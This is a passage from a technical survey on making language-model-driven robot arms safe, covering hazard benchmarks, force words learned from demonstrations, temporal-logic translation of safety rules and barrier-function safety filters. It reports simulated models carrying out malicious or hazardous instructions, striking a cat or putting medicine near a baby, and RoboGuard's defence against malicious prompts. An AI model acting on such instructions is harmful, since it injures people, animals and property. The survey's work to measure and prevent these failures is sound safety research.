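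Twelve of the 13 models refused between 82.8% and 99.1% of the malicious commands, and the smallest refused 63.3%. All 13 accepted every ordinary command. They did much worse at planning, where OpenAI's o1 had the highest success rate at 44.75%, followed by GPT-4o at 41.75%. No model with eight billion parameters or fewer got above 8%.

These figures probably overstate how often the models missed a hazard. The planning prompt includes the desired final state, which in the kettle scenario includes the wire no longer being dangerous, so the model doesn't have to notice the wire unaided. Missing steps accounted for 34 percentage points of o1's failures, but only 9.5 of those points involved actions that the researchers had added for particular scenarios, while the other 24.5 involved standard actions such as grasping and opening. A further 12.25 points came from plans that broke the format rules.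 Some failures would not be very dangerous. For example, a plan that puts soup into a microwave without opening the door fails the test, but would probably just spill the soup. SAFEL is therefore better evidence that these older models lost track of preconditions than that they overlooked unstated dangers.

Ma and colleagues describe SAFEL differently, citing it as showing that a plan can satisfy its preconditions and still fail dangerously, and attributing three types of failure to it. Their example of one type is the instruction "quickly grasp a fragile glass", which may require more acceleration than friction allows. SAFEL contains neither that example nor the three types. It represents a grasp as a symbol without speed, mass or friction, and Son and colleagues acknowledge that their method omits the dynamics of actuation. Their main finding is almost the opposite, that most plans failed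 because preconditions were not met. The physics of the fragile glass is sound, as the grip calculation for the handover showed, but SAFEL is not evidence for it. Ma and colleagues' source for the three requirements had the same problem, so it is worth checking their other references before relying on them.

*SafeMind* (2025) separates spoken from unspoken constraints more clearly. Its benchmark has 5,558 samples, each with an instruction and a generated image. The model writes a list of actions, and GPT-4 compares the list with the expected behaviour. The table gives the lowest and highest shares of safe responses among seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

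| Type of task | Example | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction | Pour hot water near the dog | 5.1% | 11.6% |
| Harmless instruction, dangerous scene | Turn on the microwave while a cat is inside | 9.5% | 29.1% |
| Several steps, safe order left to the model | Fill the pot before turning on the stove | 31.0% | 64.3% |
| Instruction that states the constraint | Pour the oil within two steps of switching on the stove | 58.7% | 90.7% |

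The tasks also differ in other ways, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but the models did far better when the instruction contained a rule than when it only contained a danger. The first example includes both hot water and a dog, yet the models mostly went ahead. In SAFEL, by contrast, nearly all models refused malicious commands, probably because SAFEL asked them to classify the command as safe or unsafe, whereas *SafeMind* asked for actions.

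Written rules can fill part of the gap. *SafeMind* also presents an agent that looks up relevant safety rules and checks its plan against them at several stages. One rule is to avoid placing electronic devices near water, which covers the case of the arm at the table. Using GPT-4o, this agent responded safely to 72.8% of the dangerous scenes, compared with 42.2% for the best of five existing agent designs. But the rules came from 300 tasks in the same benchmark, so the gain would probably be smaller in an unfamiliar kitchen.

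All these models are from 2025 or earlier. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve mostly newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon, on controlling a simulated arm. In the 91 hazardous scenes, the task cannot be finished safely, so the robot should decline. On average, the models caused harm in 49.7% of episodes when only the image revealed the hazard, 34.4% when the original instruction hinted at it, and 25.2% when the words alone made it plain.

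A model told to fetch a drink can miss a hazard that it would identify if asked directly. When Chang and colleagues asked whether carrying out each instruction would be risky, ten of the twelve models answered yes for more than 87% of the instructions. When the same models controlled the arm, only Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon declined in more than 70% of episodes. In almost half of the harmful episodes, the model's written reasoning never mentioned the victim or identified the hazard. The models performed especially poorly when the harm would come later. They caused harm in 61.1% of the poisoning episodes, in which the robot might put medicine within a baby's reach. They declined only 18.9% of the tasks that threatened property, such as the one with the laptop.

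### What the training text leaves out

Ma and colleagues trace part of the problem to the text that language models are trained on. It rarely includes the point of contact, the direction of a force or the friction, and it describes results more often than the process. A novel may mention that a waiter handed over a glass, but not where or how firmly the waiter held it. They add that the usual training for helpful and harmless answers is based only on the words. A plan for "clear the table quickly" can therefore score well even if carrying it out would break the plates.

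This argument does not apply equally to the three requirements. Data sheets and tables of friction coefficients are also text, so a model trained on them may well give the correct elbow limit for the Franka or a plausible friction range for wet glass. But it cannot learn from text how wet a particular glass is. Recordings from robots could help with that, but Zhang and colleagues report that data on failed and nearly failed contacts are scarce, and that current models still misinterpret limits on force, region and tolerance.

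### One sentence, thousands of control cycles

During a two-second handover, a controller running at 1,000 cycles a second goes through 2,000 cycles on a single spoken instruction. In the tests by Chang and colleagues, each vision-language-action model worked from one instruction for up to 520 steps. During the handover, the person may reach for the glass or pull the laptop closer. Ma and colleagues warn that a plan can remain internally valid after the scene it was based on has changed.

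Chang and colleagues report that 88% of the general-purpose models' safe refusals came before the arm moved. That is partly because every hazard in the test was visible from the beginning, so it remains unclear how well the models would notice one that appeared halfway through. Spoken corrections come late. If saying "Stop!" takes half a second, a glass moving at 0.5 m/s travels 25 cm before the word is finished, and the software still has to recognise it.

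The difference in speed matters less for a limit that somebody has translated in advance. Once "at most 10 N" has been translated, the controller can check it in every cycle without using language. But if a limit depends on changing facts, such as where the person's hand is, the specification must also include how often a sensor has to update them.

### Whether the robot obeys

In the last row of the *SafeMind* table, the better models followed stated constraints about 90% of the time, which is encouraging. But those constraints concerned the content, order and timing of steps in a written plan, and no robot moved. Time windows caused the most violations across the agent designs, which *SafeMind* attributes to mistakes in counting steps. A model that miscounts two steps may also mishandle a limit in newtons, so that should be tested separately.

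A real arm can break a stated force limit because its policy outputs only gripper positions, so it cannot command a force, or because it lacks a sensor that would reveal the violation. *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) adds that many vision-language-action models use language mainly to set the goal, and that their action representations were not designed to match the distinctions that words make. Such a model may treat "hand me the glass" and "hand me the glass, pressing with at most 10 N" as nearly the same instruction.

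A model can also notice a danger, try to avoid it, and still cause harm. Chang and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to close a microwave while a cat sat in the path of the door. The model planned to keep clear of the cat but still hit it. In 67.6% of the harmful episodes with Claude Fable 5.2, the model had noticed the danger and tried to work around it. In one, it put medicine next to a baby while "staying clear of the baby", which guards against a collision but not against poisoning.

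Adding a reminder to the prompt that the people and animals in the images were living beings reduced the average rate of harm from 37.4% to 30.4%. Asking the models to reason briefly before acting made almost no difference. A seven-point reduction would not justify relying on the prompt to limit force when the controller could enforce the limit.

### Learning "gently" from demonstrations

A serious objection to this argument is that a vision-language-action model might learn suitable speeds and forces from demonstrations, much as people learn to hand over a glass without being told what speed or force to use. The model might then also learn what "gently" means.

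Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tabero*, tried this in simulation with nine tasks in which a Franka arm handles objects. They replayed existing demonstrations with the gripper's stiffness set to either 2,000 or 200 newtons per metre and its damping scaled in proportion. They added "firmly" or "tightly" to the instructions for the stiff grip and "gently" or "softly" to those for the soft one. The model learned to predict a gripping force as well as a motion, and a separate controller used simulated touch sensors to produce that force. Peak force in the table is the average of the highest 5% of readings.

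| Word in the instruction | In the training data | Average grip force | Peak grip force | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Firmly" or "tightly" | Yes | 32.4 N | 62.7 N | 86% |
| "Gently" or "softly" | Yes | 3.7 N | 11.4 N | 52% |
| "Lightly" | No | 14.5 N | 40.8 N | 61% |
| "Forcefully" | No | 18.1 N | 49.7 N | 64% |

The model clearly learned the trained words, so adverbs can influence force, but unfamiliar words worked less well. Wu and colleagues consider the forces consistent with the words' meanings, but "lightly" produced almost four times the force of "gently" and not much less than "forcefully". A gentler grip was also less reliable. With a less extreme setting, a quarter of full stiffness, "gently" averaged 8.5 N and the model completed 79% of the tasks.

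In this experiment, the model learned what "firmly" and "gently" meant from forces that the researchers chose when they set the gripper and labelled the recordings. A version with only vision and language, trained on recordings with plain open and close commands, gripped with 35.8 N for "firmly" and 34.6 N for "gently", so the word made almost no difference. Another version also had no touch input but was trained with target forces, and it gripped with 30.4 N for "firmly" and 3.1 N for "gently". A version with touch input but no target forces gripped with less than 3 N in both cases and completed only 1% of the gentle tasks.

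A learned force may not suit another object. The figures are totals for both fingers, so "gently" means a little under 2 N per finger, while the glass of water in the earlier calculation needs 3.7 N per finger to stay in the grip. A model that used the same force on the glass would drop it. The model might adjust its force when it sees a glass, but the experiment doesn't test that.

*Tactile-VLA* (2025) tested whether force words learned with one object transfer to another. Its model pulled out and inserted a USB plug with 0.51 N for "softly" and 2.57 N for "hard". It then handled a charger, for which its demonstrations had included no words about force, and used 4.68 N and 9.13 N. The model still used more force for "hard" than for "softly", but its "softly" on the charger was nearly twice as forceful as its "hard" on the plug. The higher forces may be right for a stiffer connector, but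 a safety engineer cannot use the words to predict the greatest force to expect.

Most demonstrations contain no force labels. *FORTH* (2026) describes the force in the logs of policies that learn it only implicitly as "whatever the policy found sufficient". A grip sufficient to lift the glass may be too strong for a thin plastic cup. Safe examples don't reliably produce a safe policy either, as Tölle and colleagues showed with their air-hockey robot. When Chang and colleagues trained π0.5 further on demonstrations without hazards, its rate of harm in the hazardous scenes rose from 19.0% to 34.6%. The model had become better at carrying out instructions, and none of the demonstrations showed it when to decline.

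Learned meanings are still useful for choosing among safe motions. A policy can interpret "gently" and "quickly" in any way, as long as the controller keeps the grip force between the minimum needed to hold the glass and the maximum the glass can withstand.

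## Translating instructions into temporal logic

A controller can keep grip force within fixed limits without any information about the task. But a rule such as "never carry the glass over the laptop" covers a whole motion and often applies only under a condition. For a program to check such a rule, the rule must be written in a language that can express order and time, usually temporal logic.

### Linear temporal logic

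Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats the robot's behaviour as a sequence of moments. At each moment, basic statements such as "the gripper is holding the glass" are either true or false. Logicians call these statements atomic propositions. LTL joins them with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and adds operators for time:

| Operator | Meaning | Example from the handover |
|---|---|---|
| G p | p holds at every moment from now on | The glass always stays upright |
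| F p | p holds at some moment, now or later | The person gets the glass eventually |
| X p | p holds at the next moment | The arm stops right after a contact |
| p U q | q holds at some moment, and p holds until then | The gripper stays closed until the person holds the glass |

To translate "never carry the glass over the laptop", we start with "never", which becomes G ¬. "Carry over" combines two propositions that must not be true together:

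G ¬(holding(glass) ∧ over(glass, laptop))

The same rule can take the form of a condition:

G(holding(glass) → ¬over(glass, laptop))

We still have to define "over" by something the robot can measure. Let d_g be the horizontal gap between the outlines of the glass and the laptop as seen from above, with a negative value if they overlap. Taken literally, "over" means d_g < 0, but then the glass could pass a millimetre from the keyboard. The hazard list for this table requires 15 cm, so we define over(glass, laptop) as d_g < 0.15. Height plays no part, because water falls from any height. The list also limits the rule to containers that may hold liquid:

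G((holding(glass) ∧ may_hold_liquid(glass)) → ¬over(glass, laptop))

A robot breaks this rule at a definite moment, so a program can report the violation at once. Rules with F are harder to monitor. If the rule is that the robot eventually lets go of the glass, the robot can hold the glass for an hour without violating the rule, since it might still let go later. LTL has no clock for setting a deadline.

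### Signal temporal logic and the robustness score

Signal temporal logic (STL) works with measured quantities instead of true-or-false propositions, and its operators have time limits. For example, F_[0,5] p means that p holds at some moment in the next five seconds.

The rule "within half a metre of a person, move no faster than 0.25 m/s" needs two measurements. Let d be the shortest distance between the person and any part of the arm or the glass, and v the speed of the fastest-moving part. For a handover that lasts T seconds, the rule is

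G_[0,T](d ≤ 0.5 → v ≤ 0.25)

STL can also measure how well a motion satisfies a rule. This number, called robustness, is positive if the motion satisfies the rule and negative if it breaks it. Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, give the standard method. Each comparison becomes a margin, such as 0.25 − v for the speed limit. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "always" takes the smallest value over time. Since "if A then B" means the same as "not A, or B", the score at one moment is

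ρ = max(d − 0.5, 0.25 − v)

Here it is for two moments of a handover:

| Distance | Speed | d − 0.5 | 0.25 − v | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m | 0.5 m/s | +0.10 | −0.25 | +0.10 |
| 0.4 m | 0.3 m/s | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

At the first moment, the arm is moving at twice the speed limit but is far enough away that the limit doesn't apply. At the second, it breaks the rule. A motion that includes both moments scores −0.05 or lower, because "always" keeps the worst value. The score therefore doesn't distinguish a violation that lasts a hundredth of a second from one that lasts the whole handover.

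The formula also compares metres with metres per second, which has no physical meaning. If we record the speed in millimetres per second, the speed margin at the second moment becomes −50 and the score becomes −0.10. The sign is the same, but the score now comes from the distance. A planner trying to raise the score would therefore slow the arm slightly with the original units, but back the arm away with the new ones.

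Dividing each margin by its limit removes the units. Both margins at the second moment are then −0.2, so being 20% too close counts as much as being 20% too fast, and someone has to decide whether the two are equally bad.

A positive score doesn't guarantee that the arm can keep to the rule. Suppose the person leans in at 1.6 m/s at the first moment, and the arm can brake at 2 m/s² (illustrative numbers). The arm takes an eighth of a second to slow to 0.25 m/s, during which the gap shrinks by about 25 cm. The person comes within half a metre well before the arm is slow enough. Preventing this requires a safety filter that slows the arm earlier.

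### From sentence to formula

Writing such formulas by hand takes training, so researchers have built programs that translate ordinary sentences. Most of these programs first split the sentence into phrases that describe the world and words that give the logical structure. In our first rule, "carry the glass over the laptop" describes the world, and a placeholder takes its place:

Never p1

The instruction "never hold a glass over the laptop" becomes G ¬p1, where p1 is a placeholder for "hold a glass over the laptop". The translation program then grounds p1 in propositions from the robot's vocabulary, here holding(glass) ∧ over(glass, laptop). Some programs ground the phrases first and then build the formula. A person or another program checks the result, which then goes to a planner that searches for a motion satisfying it, or to a monitor that watches for violations.

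*GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on grounding. Its program receives a list of all the types (such as items and locations), predicates (such as "deliver") and names of individual things that the robot's software can express. A small language model picks the predicate for a phrase, then picks from only the names whose type fits that predicate. The model can still choose the wrong item, but it cannot invent one or put a location where an item belongs.

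Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, go further by replacing text generation with a fixed set of questions about the instruction, such as whether the robot must never go to a certain place. A small model answers the questions, and a program assembles the formula from the answers. This takes about a second per instruction on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. An engineer can also read the question list to see every kind of rule the translator can produce and easily spot missing ones. For nested sentences that no fixed list covers, a slower version builds the formula one level at a time.

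*ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model with four billion parameters to translate instructions into STL and leaves arithmetic to ordinary programs, such as one that converts "30 minutes" into 1,800 seconds and another that converts feet into metres. No such program can convert "quickly" into a number, so a translator given our request must either invent the time limit T in F_[0,T] holds(person, glass) or ask for one. The rules about the laptop and the person come from the hazard list, and the translator only puts them into a form that a program can check.

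### How often the translation is right

*SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether general-purpose models can translate household safety rules into LTL. Experts wrote templates such as "do not put a liquid next to sophisticated electronics", and a program filled in the objects in each simulated home. The table compares *SENTINEL*'s results with those of the other researchers. Percentages are the share of formulas counted as correct.

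| Translator | Test | Correct | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GinSign | Search and rescue, traffic lights, warehouse | 93.4%, 98.3%, 95.0% | Equivalent LTL formula, with every phrase grounded correctly |
| Claude Opus 5.5, tested by Schön and colleagues | Errands, unfamiliar nested sentences, mine rover | 91.0%, 74.0%, 97.2% | Equivalent LTL formula |
| GPT-6 Astra, same tests | Same | 88.5%, 73.3%, 96.2% | Same |
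| Claude Opus 4.7, tested by Zhan and colleagues | Household safety rules | 76.4% | Equivalent LTL formula |
| ReasonSTL | Engineering requirements in English | 51.0% | Same structure and signals, and nearly the same numbers |

A program can check whether two formulas are equivalent, meaning that exactly the same sequences of events satisfy both. This is a fair test of translation, but it needs a correct formula to compare with, and nobody has one for a new rule in a new kitchen. Accuracy measured this way also doesn't show whether the rule was sensible or whether the robot can sense what the formula refers to.

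The GinSign results show how much depends on grounding. On the same tests, an older system, Lang2LTL, got the logical structure right every time, but only 38.8% to 73.6% of its formulas were correct once grounding counted too. The warehouse was the hardest because people call the same item by different names, such as "bookbag" for a backpack. GinSign's own high scores are for vocabularies it had seen in training, whereas a household robot would constantly meet unfamiliar objects and requests. When English and colleagues held some predicates back from training, GinSign's score for choosing the right ones fell from 100% to between 73% and 86%, on a measure that penalises both wrong and missed choices.

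The STL result is much lower, partly because STL formulas also need correct numbers and units, and partly because the scoring was strict. A formula counted as wrong if its signal was named "rotational_speed" instead of "rpm". When people judged 100 of the English formulas by their meaning, ReasonSTL scored 53% and Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 26% to 53%. Newer models would probably do better, but even a large improvement would leave many formulas wrong. Ye and colleagues advise having experts review every formula before it is used in a safety-critical system.

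Translation accuracy also depends on the kind of rule. Zhan and colleagues found that unconditional bans are comparatively easy to translate, while conditional bans are much harder. "Never put food on the floor" would be an unconditional ban. Their example of a conditional ban is that paper must not be near the stove if the stove is on. GPT-5, an earlier model, correctly translated 99.3% of the rules about the order of events but only 36.7% of the bans. Both of our rules are conditional bans, as are most useful rules about hazards.

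### Valid formulas with the wrong meaning

Schön and colleagues' translator can produce only valid formulas, yet one in five was wrong on the errands test. Some of these mistakes are hard to see. Ye and colleagues describe one in a requirement for pointing an antenna. Whenever the pitch exceeds 0.8 degrees during a two-minute manoeuvre, it must fall below 0.5 within 15 seconds. ReasonSTL put this condition outside the "always", so it applied only at the first moment. The same slip in our speed rule would give

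d ≤ 0.5 → v ≤ 0.25

without the G. A monitor would then check the speed once, before the arm had started to move.

Verbs of motion cause another mistake. Given a requirement that began "if the current surges past 75 amperes", GPT-5.4 applied the condition only at the instant the current crosses 75, but it should apply for as long as the current is higher. Ye and colleagues found this type of error in 40% of the wrong formulas they examined. A translator could make the same mistake if someone phrases our rule as "when you come within half a metre of a person, slow to 0.25 m/s", and the arm could then speed up again while still within that distance.

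"Until" is also easy to mistranslate, because the formula p U q requires q to happen eventually. If a rule written with U requires the gripper to stay closed until the person holds the glass, and the person decides not to take it, the robot has broken the rule even if it never lets go. The weak until, W, drops that requirement and is usually what people mean. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) uses both operators for the same kind of sentence. It translates "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge" with U, so a robot that touches neither the pie nor the fish violates the formula, but its longer examples use W.

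A formula published as a good example can still be too weak. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a model's reasoning is that the robot should not block a doorway and "must leave immediately" if it goes there, but the model's formula, G(goto(doorway) → F ¬goto(doorway)), only requires the robot to leave eventually. STL could set a deadline with an operator such as F_[0,5].

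Sometimes an instruction has two meanings. Fushimi and colleagues use the example "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A", which could require the robot to avoid A on the way to either place or only on the way to C. Their program keeps both readings and gives each a plausibility score, so that the user can compare the resulting paths and choose. "Hand me the glass or put it on the table, keeping clear of the laptop" has the same ambiguity, and under one reading the robot may pass the glass over the keyboard when handing it to the user.

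An expert can catch many of these mistakes by reading the formula, and Yang and colleagues cite evidence that even experts find checking a formula easier than writing one. People who can't read the notation can instead look at test motions and say which are acceptable. For the speed rule, one motion could start slowly and far away, then reach a distance of 0.4 m and a speed of 0.3 m/s after three seconds. A correct formula rejects this motion, but the version without G accepts it. Another motion could cross the half-metre line at 0.2 m/s and then speed up, which exposes the mistake about crossing.

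### Predicates, numbers and units

Even a correctly translated formula can be useless if the robot cannot tell whether its propositions are true. In their main experiments, Yang and colleagues took the positions and states of objects from the simulator, so no object was missing or misidentified. A real arm has to infer from a camera image whether may_hold_liquid(glass) is true.

RoboGuard generates its formulas from a map of the objects the robot has detected so far, so it generates no rule about a person until that person appears on the map. Ravichandran and colleagues, who developed RoboGuard, acknowledge that a badly wrong map leads to wrong formulas.

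Conditional rules can hide this kind of failure. If a robot never recognises the laptop, it never detects the glass over it, so the monitor reports no violations even while water drips onto the keyboard. Logging how often each condition was true, as well as how often the robot broke the rule, can help reveal the problem. If the laptop was on the table all day and the log never records it, the detector is at fault.

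Wrong numbers are easy to miss because the formula looks right. Ye and colleagues found such an error in their own test set, where a requirement to stay within 5 cm of a target had become limits of 5 mm on either side. Their scoring accepts any number within 0.1 of the reference. If that tolerance is absolute, as it appears to be, the scoring would miss this error in a formula that uses metres. It would also accept a speed limit of 0.34 m/s when the reference is 0.25 m/s. For a robot arm, the tolerance should depend on the quantity.

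Time bounds also have units. Fushimi and colleagues count time in whole steps, so the interval [0,10] lasts ten seconds only if each step lasts one second. In a controller that runs 1,000 times a second, it would last a hundredth of a second.

None of these checks would reveal a limit that was wrong from the start. By the impact formula, our arm moving at 0.25 m/s would exceed the force limit for a hand trapped against the table. The temporal logic formula translates the speed rule correctly, but the rule's speed limit is too high, at least wherever the arm could trap a hand. Somebody has to trace each number back to the calculation or standard it came from.

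### Enforcing the rules on a plan

Yang and colleagues were among the first to put translated rules between a language model and a robot. Their Safety Chip turns the formulas into an automaton, a diagram of states with events that lead from one to the next. The rule that the gripper stays closed until the person holds the glass needs three states: waiting, handed over and violated. Before the robot acts, a program checks which state the action would lead to and blocks the action if that state is forbidden. The language model then receives an explanation and tries again.

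They tested the Safety Chip with GPT-4 on 20 simulated household tasks, with one to five rules per task. In the more realistic set, the model kept all the rules in 56% of runs when it had them only as English text in its prompt. With the Safety Chip, it kept them in 94% of runs, and in 100% once experts had checked the formulas. The design almost guarantees the 100%, since the program blocks anything the formulas forbid and the simulator never gives it a wrong fact. The gap between 94% and 100% is more informative because it shows how often translation errors led to broken rules. On a physical four-legged robot with an arm and up to ten rules, the figures were 34% for rules in the prompt and 100% for the checked formulas, but this test covered only two tasks.

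RoboGuard starts from broader rules, such as "do not physically harm anyone". A separate language model, which never receives the user's request, applies each rule to the objects on the robot's map and writes the resulting LTL formulas. An automaton then accepts or rejects the whole plan. In tests, RoboGuard blocked none of the safe tasks, and it reduced the share of unsafe plans carried out under malicious instructions from 92% to below 2.5%. *RoboSafe* applies a similar idea during execution by running safety predicates as code, and reports 36.8% fewer hazardous actions than leading alternatives.

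One could instead use a second language model to judge whether a plan is safe. Zhan and colleagues compared the two approaches by giving Claude Opus 4.7 up to three chances to revise its actions. Feedback from the formulas, which included the exact step that broke a rule, raised the share of safe runs by 10.8 percentage points. Feedback from another copy of the model raised it by 5.2 points, and this judge missed or misidentified the problem in nearly 83% of the unsafe runs. The comparison favours the formulas somewhat, because "safe" in this test means satisfying them.

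A plan that passes a safety check can still lead to an unsafe run. In SENTINEL, about 90% of GPT-5.5's plans were safe, but only 67.3% of its simulated runs were. The two tests used different simulators and tasks, so the size of the drop means little. In one unsafe run, the plan was to pick up a wine bottle and then open a cabinet, which broke no rule, but the robot hit something while opening the overhead door with the bottle in its hand. Reversing the steps might not have helped, because the open door could have blocked the way to the bottle. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, also warn that a valid plan may lead to contact errors from which the robot cannot recover.

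### When no plan satisfies the rules

Every added rule removes some motions, and eventually no motion that completes the task may be left. Suppose someone has put the glass of water on the closed laptop. As soon as the gripper closes on the glass, the robot is holding it over the laptop, so the first rule forbids lifting it off, even though that is the one action that would protect the laptop.

Zhan and colleagues had a similar problem with candles. Their rule required lit candles to stay at least half a metre from anything flammable, and in 100 runs of 20 candle tasks, GPT-5 never finished a task safely. They added a program that put out the candle whenever the robot saw something flammable nearby. This made some runs safe, but it would defeat the purpose of a task in which the candle has to illuminate a table with paper on it. They suggest moving the flammable objects first or finding a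 different place for the candle.

Translation errors can have the same effect. In tests whose only rules were about the order in which to visit rooms, the Safety Chip completed 98% of tasks with checked formulas and 76% with unchecked ones. In an example from RoboGuard, a model that did not reason step by step produced a set of formulas that was both too strict and too lax. It banned the doorway entirely, when the robot only needed to avoid blocking it, and left out the rule about the person.

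Before the robot moves, a program can test whether any sequence of events satisfies all the formulas together. The test must include the task, because a robot that stands still satisfies nearly every ban and the rules alone will almost always pass. For our handover, the program would check the rules together with F holds(person, glass). A pass shows only that the formulas don't contradict each other, and a planner must still find a path in the actual room. If the planner uses STL, the robustness score measures how far a plan falls short of a rule. A best possible score of −0.03 on the laptop rule, measured in metres, means the arm can keep 12 cm from the laptop but not the required 15. The owner could then accept 12 cm or move the laptop.

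The robot also needs a fallback for when it finds no plan. Yang and colleagues tried three tasks that contradicted their own rules. The Safety Chip ended each task without breaking a rule, while a model with the rules in its prompt broke them. RoboGuard discards a rejected plan and keeps only the safety formulas, which for its wheeled robot can mean staying put. An arm holding an open glass needs a better fallback, such as putting the glass down at a spot chosen in advance. The check should therefore run before the robot picks anything up.

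### Which requirements suit temporal logic

Task safety benefits most from translation into temporal logic because its rules concern objects, conditions and order, which LTL expresses directly, and a language model can help write them. STL can also express distances, speeds and deadlines. Zhan and colleagues leave limits on speed and force to future work with STL, and Ravichandran and colleagues note that LTL may be the wrong language where continuous motion is critical to safety.

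Temporal logic adds little to kinematic safety. The elbow's speed limit is the same at every moment, so putting G in front of the inequality only states what the controller already enforces. The formula may still be worth including in a specification so that one program can check a recorded motion against every requirement.

Dynamic safety falls in between. Like contact detection, a monitor reacts too late to prevent an excessive impact. But STL is useful for limits that depend on duration, such as the one for the back of the hand, which drops from 280 N to 140 N after half a second. A first attempt might be

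G(force ≤ 280) ∧ G(F_[0,0.5](force ≤ 140))

The second part requires the force to drop to 140 N or less within half a second of any moment. This rules out a steady push of 200 N, but an arm that strikes the hand with 250 N three times a second satisfies it, because the force drops between the blows. A better version starts the clock at the first touch:

G(force ≤ 280) ∧ G(touch → G_[0.5,3](force ≤ 140))

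Here "touch" is true only at the moment contact begins, so the formula should refer to the crossing. From 0.5 to 3 seconds after the first touch, any contact force above 140 N breaks the rule, even if the arm has broken contact in between.

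## Translating instructions into limits on motion

A monitor that checks the laptop rule can report that the glass has come too close, but it can't change the arm's motion. A safety filter can, but it needs the rule as an inequality that the next command must satisfy. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a filter that derives such inequalities from camera images and a language model. They tested it on a Franka Research 3 robot arm, and their main example is a cup of water that must not pass over a laptop.

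### From camera images to forbidden space

The robot first needs a map of the table. A camera that records colour and depth takes 50 to 200 pictures from known positions. Software divides each picture into objects and uses the depth readings to turn each object into a cloud of points. It merges clouds from different pictures if they overlap and look alike, so the laptop becomes a single cloud. It then names each cloud by choosing the closest match from a fixed list of categories, so an object missing from the list gets the name of something else.

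The language model GPT-4o receives the name of the object in the gripper, the name of one object on the table and a short description of the scene. It classifies each of 12 spatial relations, such as above, under and around, as safe or unsafe for the held object relative to the one on the table. It also outputs whether the arm should take extra care near the object on the table and whether the gripper may freely rotate the held object. For a cup of water and a laptop, it classifies "above" as unsafe, calls for extra care and rules out free rotation. For a dry sponge and the same laptop, it classifies "above" as safe.

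Brunke and colleagues compared two ways of prompting the model, using a set of more than 50 correct constraints. A single prompt for all the constraints produced 78% of the correct ones (recall), but only 29% of the constraints it produced were correct (precision). With a separate prompt for each question, recall rose to 99% and precision to 60%. On a list of 50, the single prompt would miss 11 constraints and add about 95 unnecessary ones, while the separate prompts would miss one at most and add about 33. Most of the remaining errors are therefore less harmful, because an unnecessary constraint wastes time, whereas a missing one can lead to a damaged laptop. However, the 99% is probably optimistic, because the researchers adjusted the prompt until it did well on the same data. Separate prompts also require many questions. For a table with 17 objects, the model must be prompted about 220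 times for each object the arm picks up, not counting repeats for a majority vote.

The software then fits a smooth shape, called a superquadric, around the forbidden space. For "above", it copies the laptop's cloud, lifts the copy out of the arm's reach and fits the shape around both, which produces a column over the laptop. A function g equals 1 on the surface of the shape and is larger outside it. In the simplest case, an ellipsoid,

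g = (x/a)² + (y/b)² + (z/c)²

where x, y and z give the position relative to the centre and a, b and c are the half-widths. Other exponents make the shape more like a box. The barrier function is h = g − 1. It tests a single point, the position of the end effector, so for our table an engineer would have to widen the shape by the radius of the glass and by the 15 cm from the hazard list.

### "Caution" as a number

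The barrier condition limits how fast h may shrink. Brunke and colleagues demonstrated caution by changing that limit from h² to h²/4:

ḣ ≥ −h² without caution

ḣ ≥ −h²/4 with caution

To see what this means in metres per second, take an ellipsoid with a half-width a of 0.3 m (an illustrative value) and let the glass approach its centre along the x axis. At a distance x from the centre, the permitted speed without caution is

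v ≤ a²h² / 2x

and caution divides it by four.

| Distance from the forbidden space | h | Permitted speed | With caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 3.0 | 0.68 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| 15 cm | 1.25 | 0.16 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| 6 cm | 0.44 | 0.024 m/s | 0.006 m/s |

Moving from 30 cm to 6 cm from the forbidden space takes at least 1.9 seconds without caution and 7.8 seconds with it. The limit applies only to motion towards that space, so the arm can still move quickly past it at a constant distance. But if the person's hand is right beside the laptop, one word from the language model calling for caution makes a quick handover impossible. The researchers set the level of caution manually for this demonstration, and the method does not show that a factor of four is right for water and electronics.

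### One optimisation for the whole arm

The filter then looks for the joint speeds u that differ least from the commanded ones, u_cmd:

minimise ‖u − u_cmd‖² + rotation penalty

subject to ḣ_i ≥ −α_i(h_i) for every constraint i

Here α_i is the approach limit, such as h² or h²/4. The constraints cover the forbidden spaces, collisions with objects, self-collision, and the limits on joint angle and speed. One quadratic program therefore enforces kinematic limits and some task limits together. It runs 45 times a second, so a glass moving at 0.5 m/s travels 11 mm between runs.

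Keeping the cup upright is only a penalty in this program. The researchers made it one because a strict limit was more likely to leave the program without a solution. A simplified version in one dimension shows the consequence. Let θ be the present tilt, ω the rotation speed, Δt the time step and w the weight of the penalty. The filter minimises

(ω − ω_cmd)² + w(θ + ωΔt)²

If the policy keeps commanding a rotation ω_cmd, the tilt stops growing only when

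θ = ω_cmd / (wΔt)

The glass then stays tilted for as long as the command lasts, and a larger command tilts it further. A glass with a radius of 3.5 cm and water 5 mm below the rim spills at about 8 degrees, and the program has no constraint that keeps θ below that angle. In the experiment, the penalty usefully cut the median rotation speed by 75%, but it does not enforce a limit.

The main test had 40 trajectories, in which a person steered the arm by remote control through three scenes while it held different objects or nothing. When the arm held a cup of water near a laptop and books, it broke a constraint in 59% of time steps without a filter and in 42% with a filter that covered only geometry. With the full filter, it broke none in any scene. In a smaller study, people moving a bottle by remote control completed 132 transports an hour with the filter and 120 without it.

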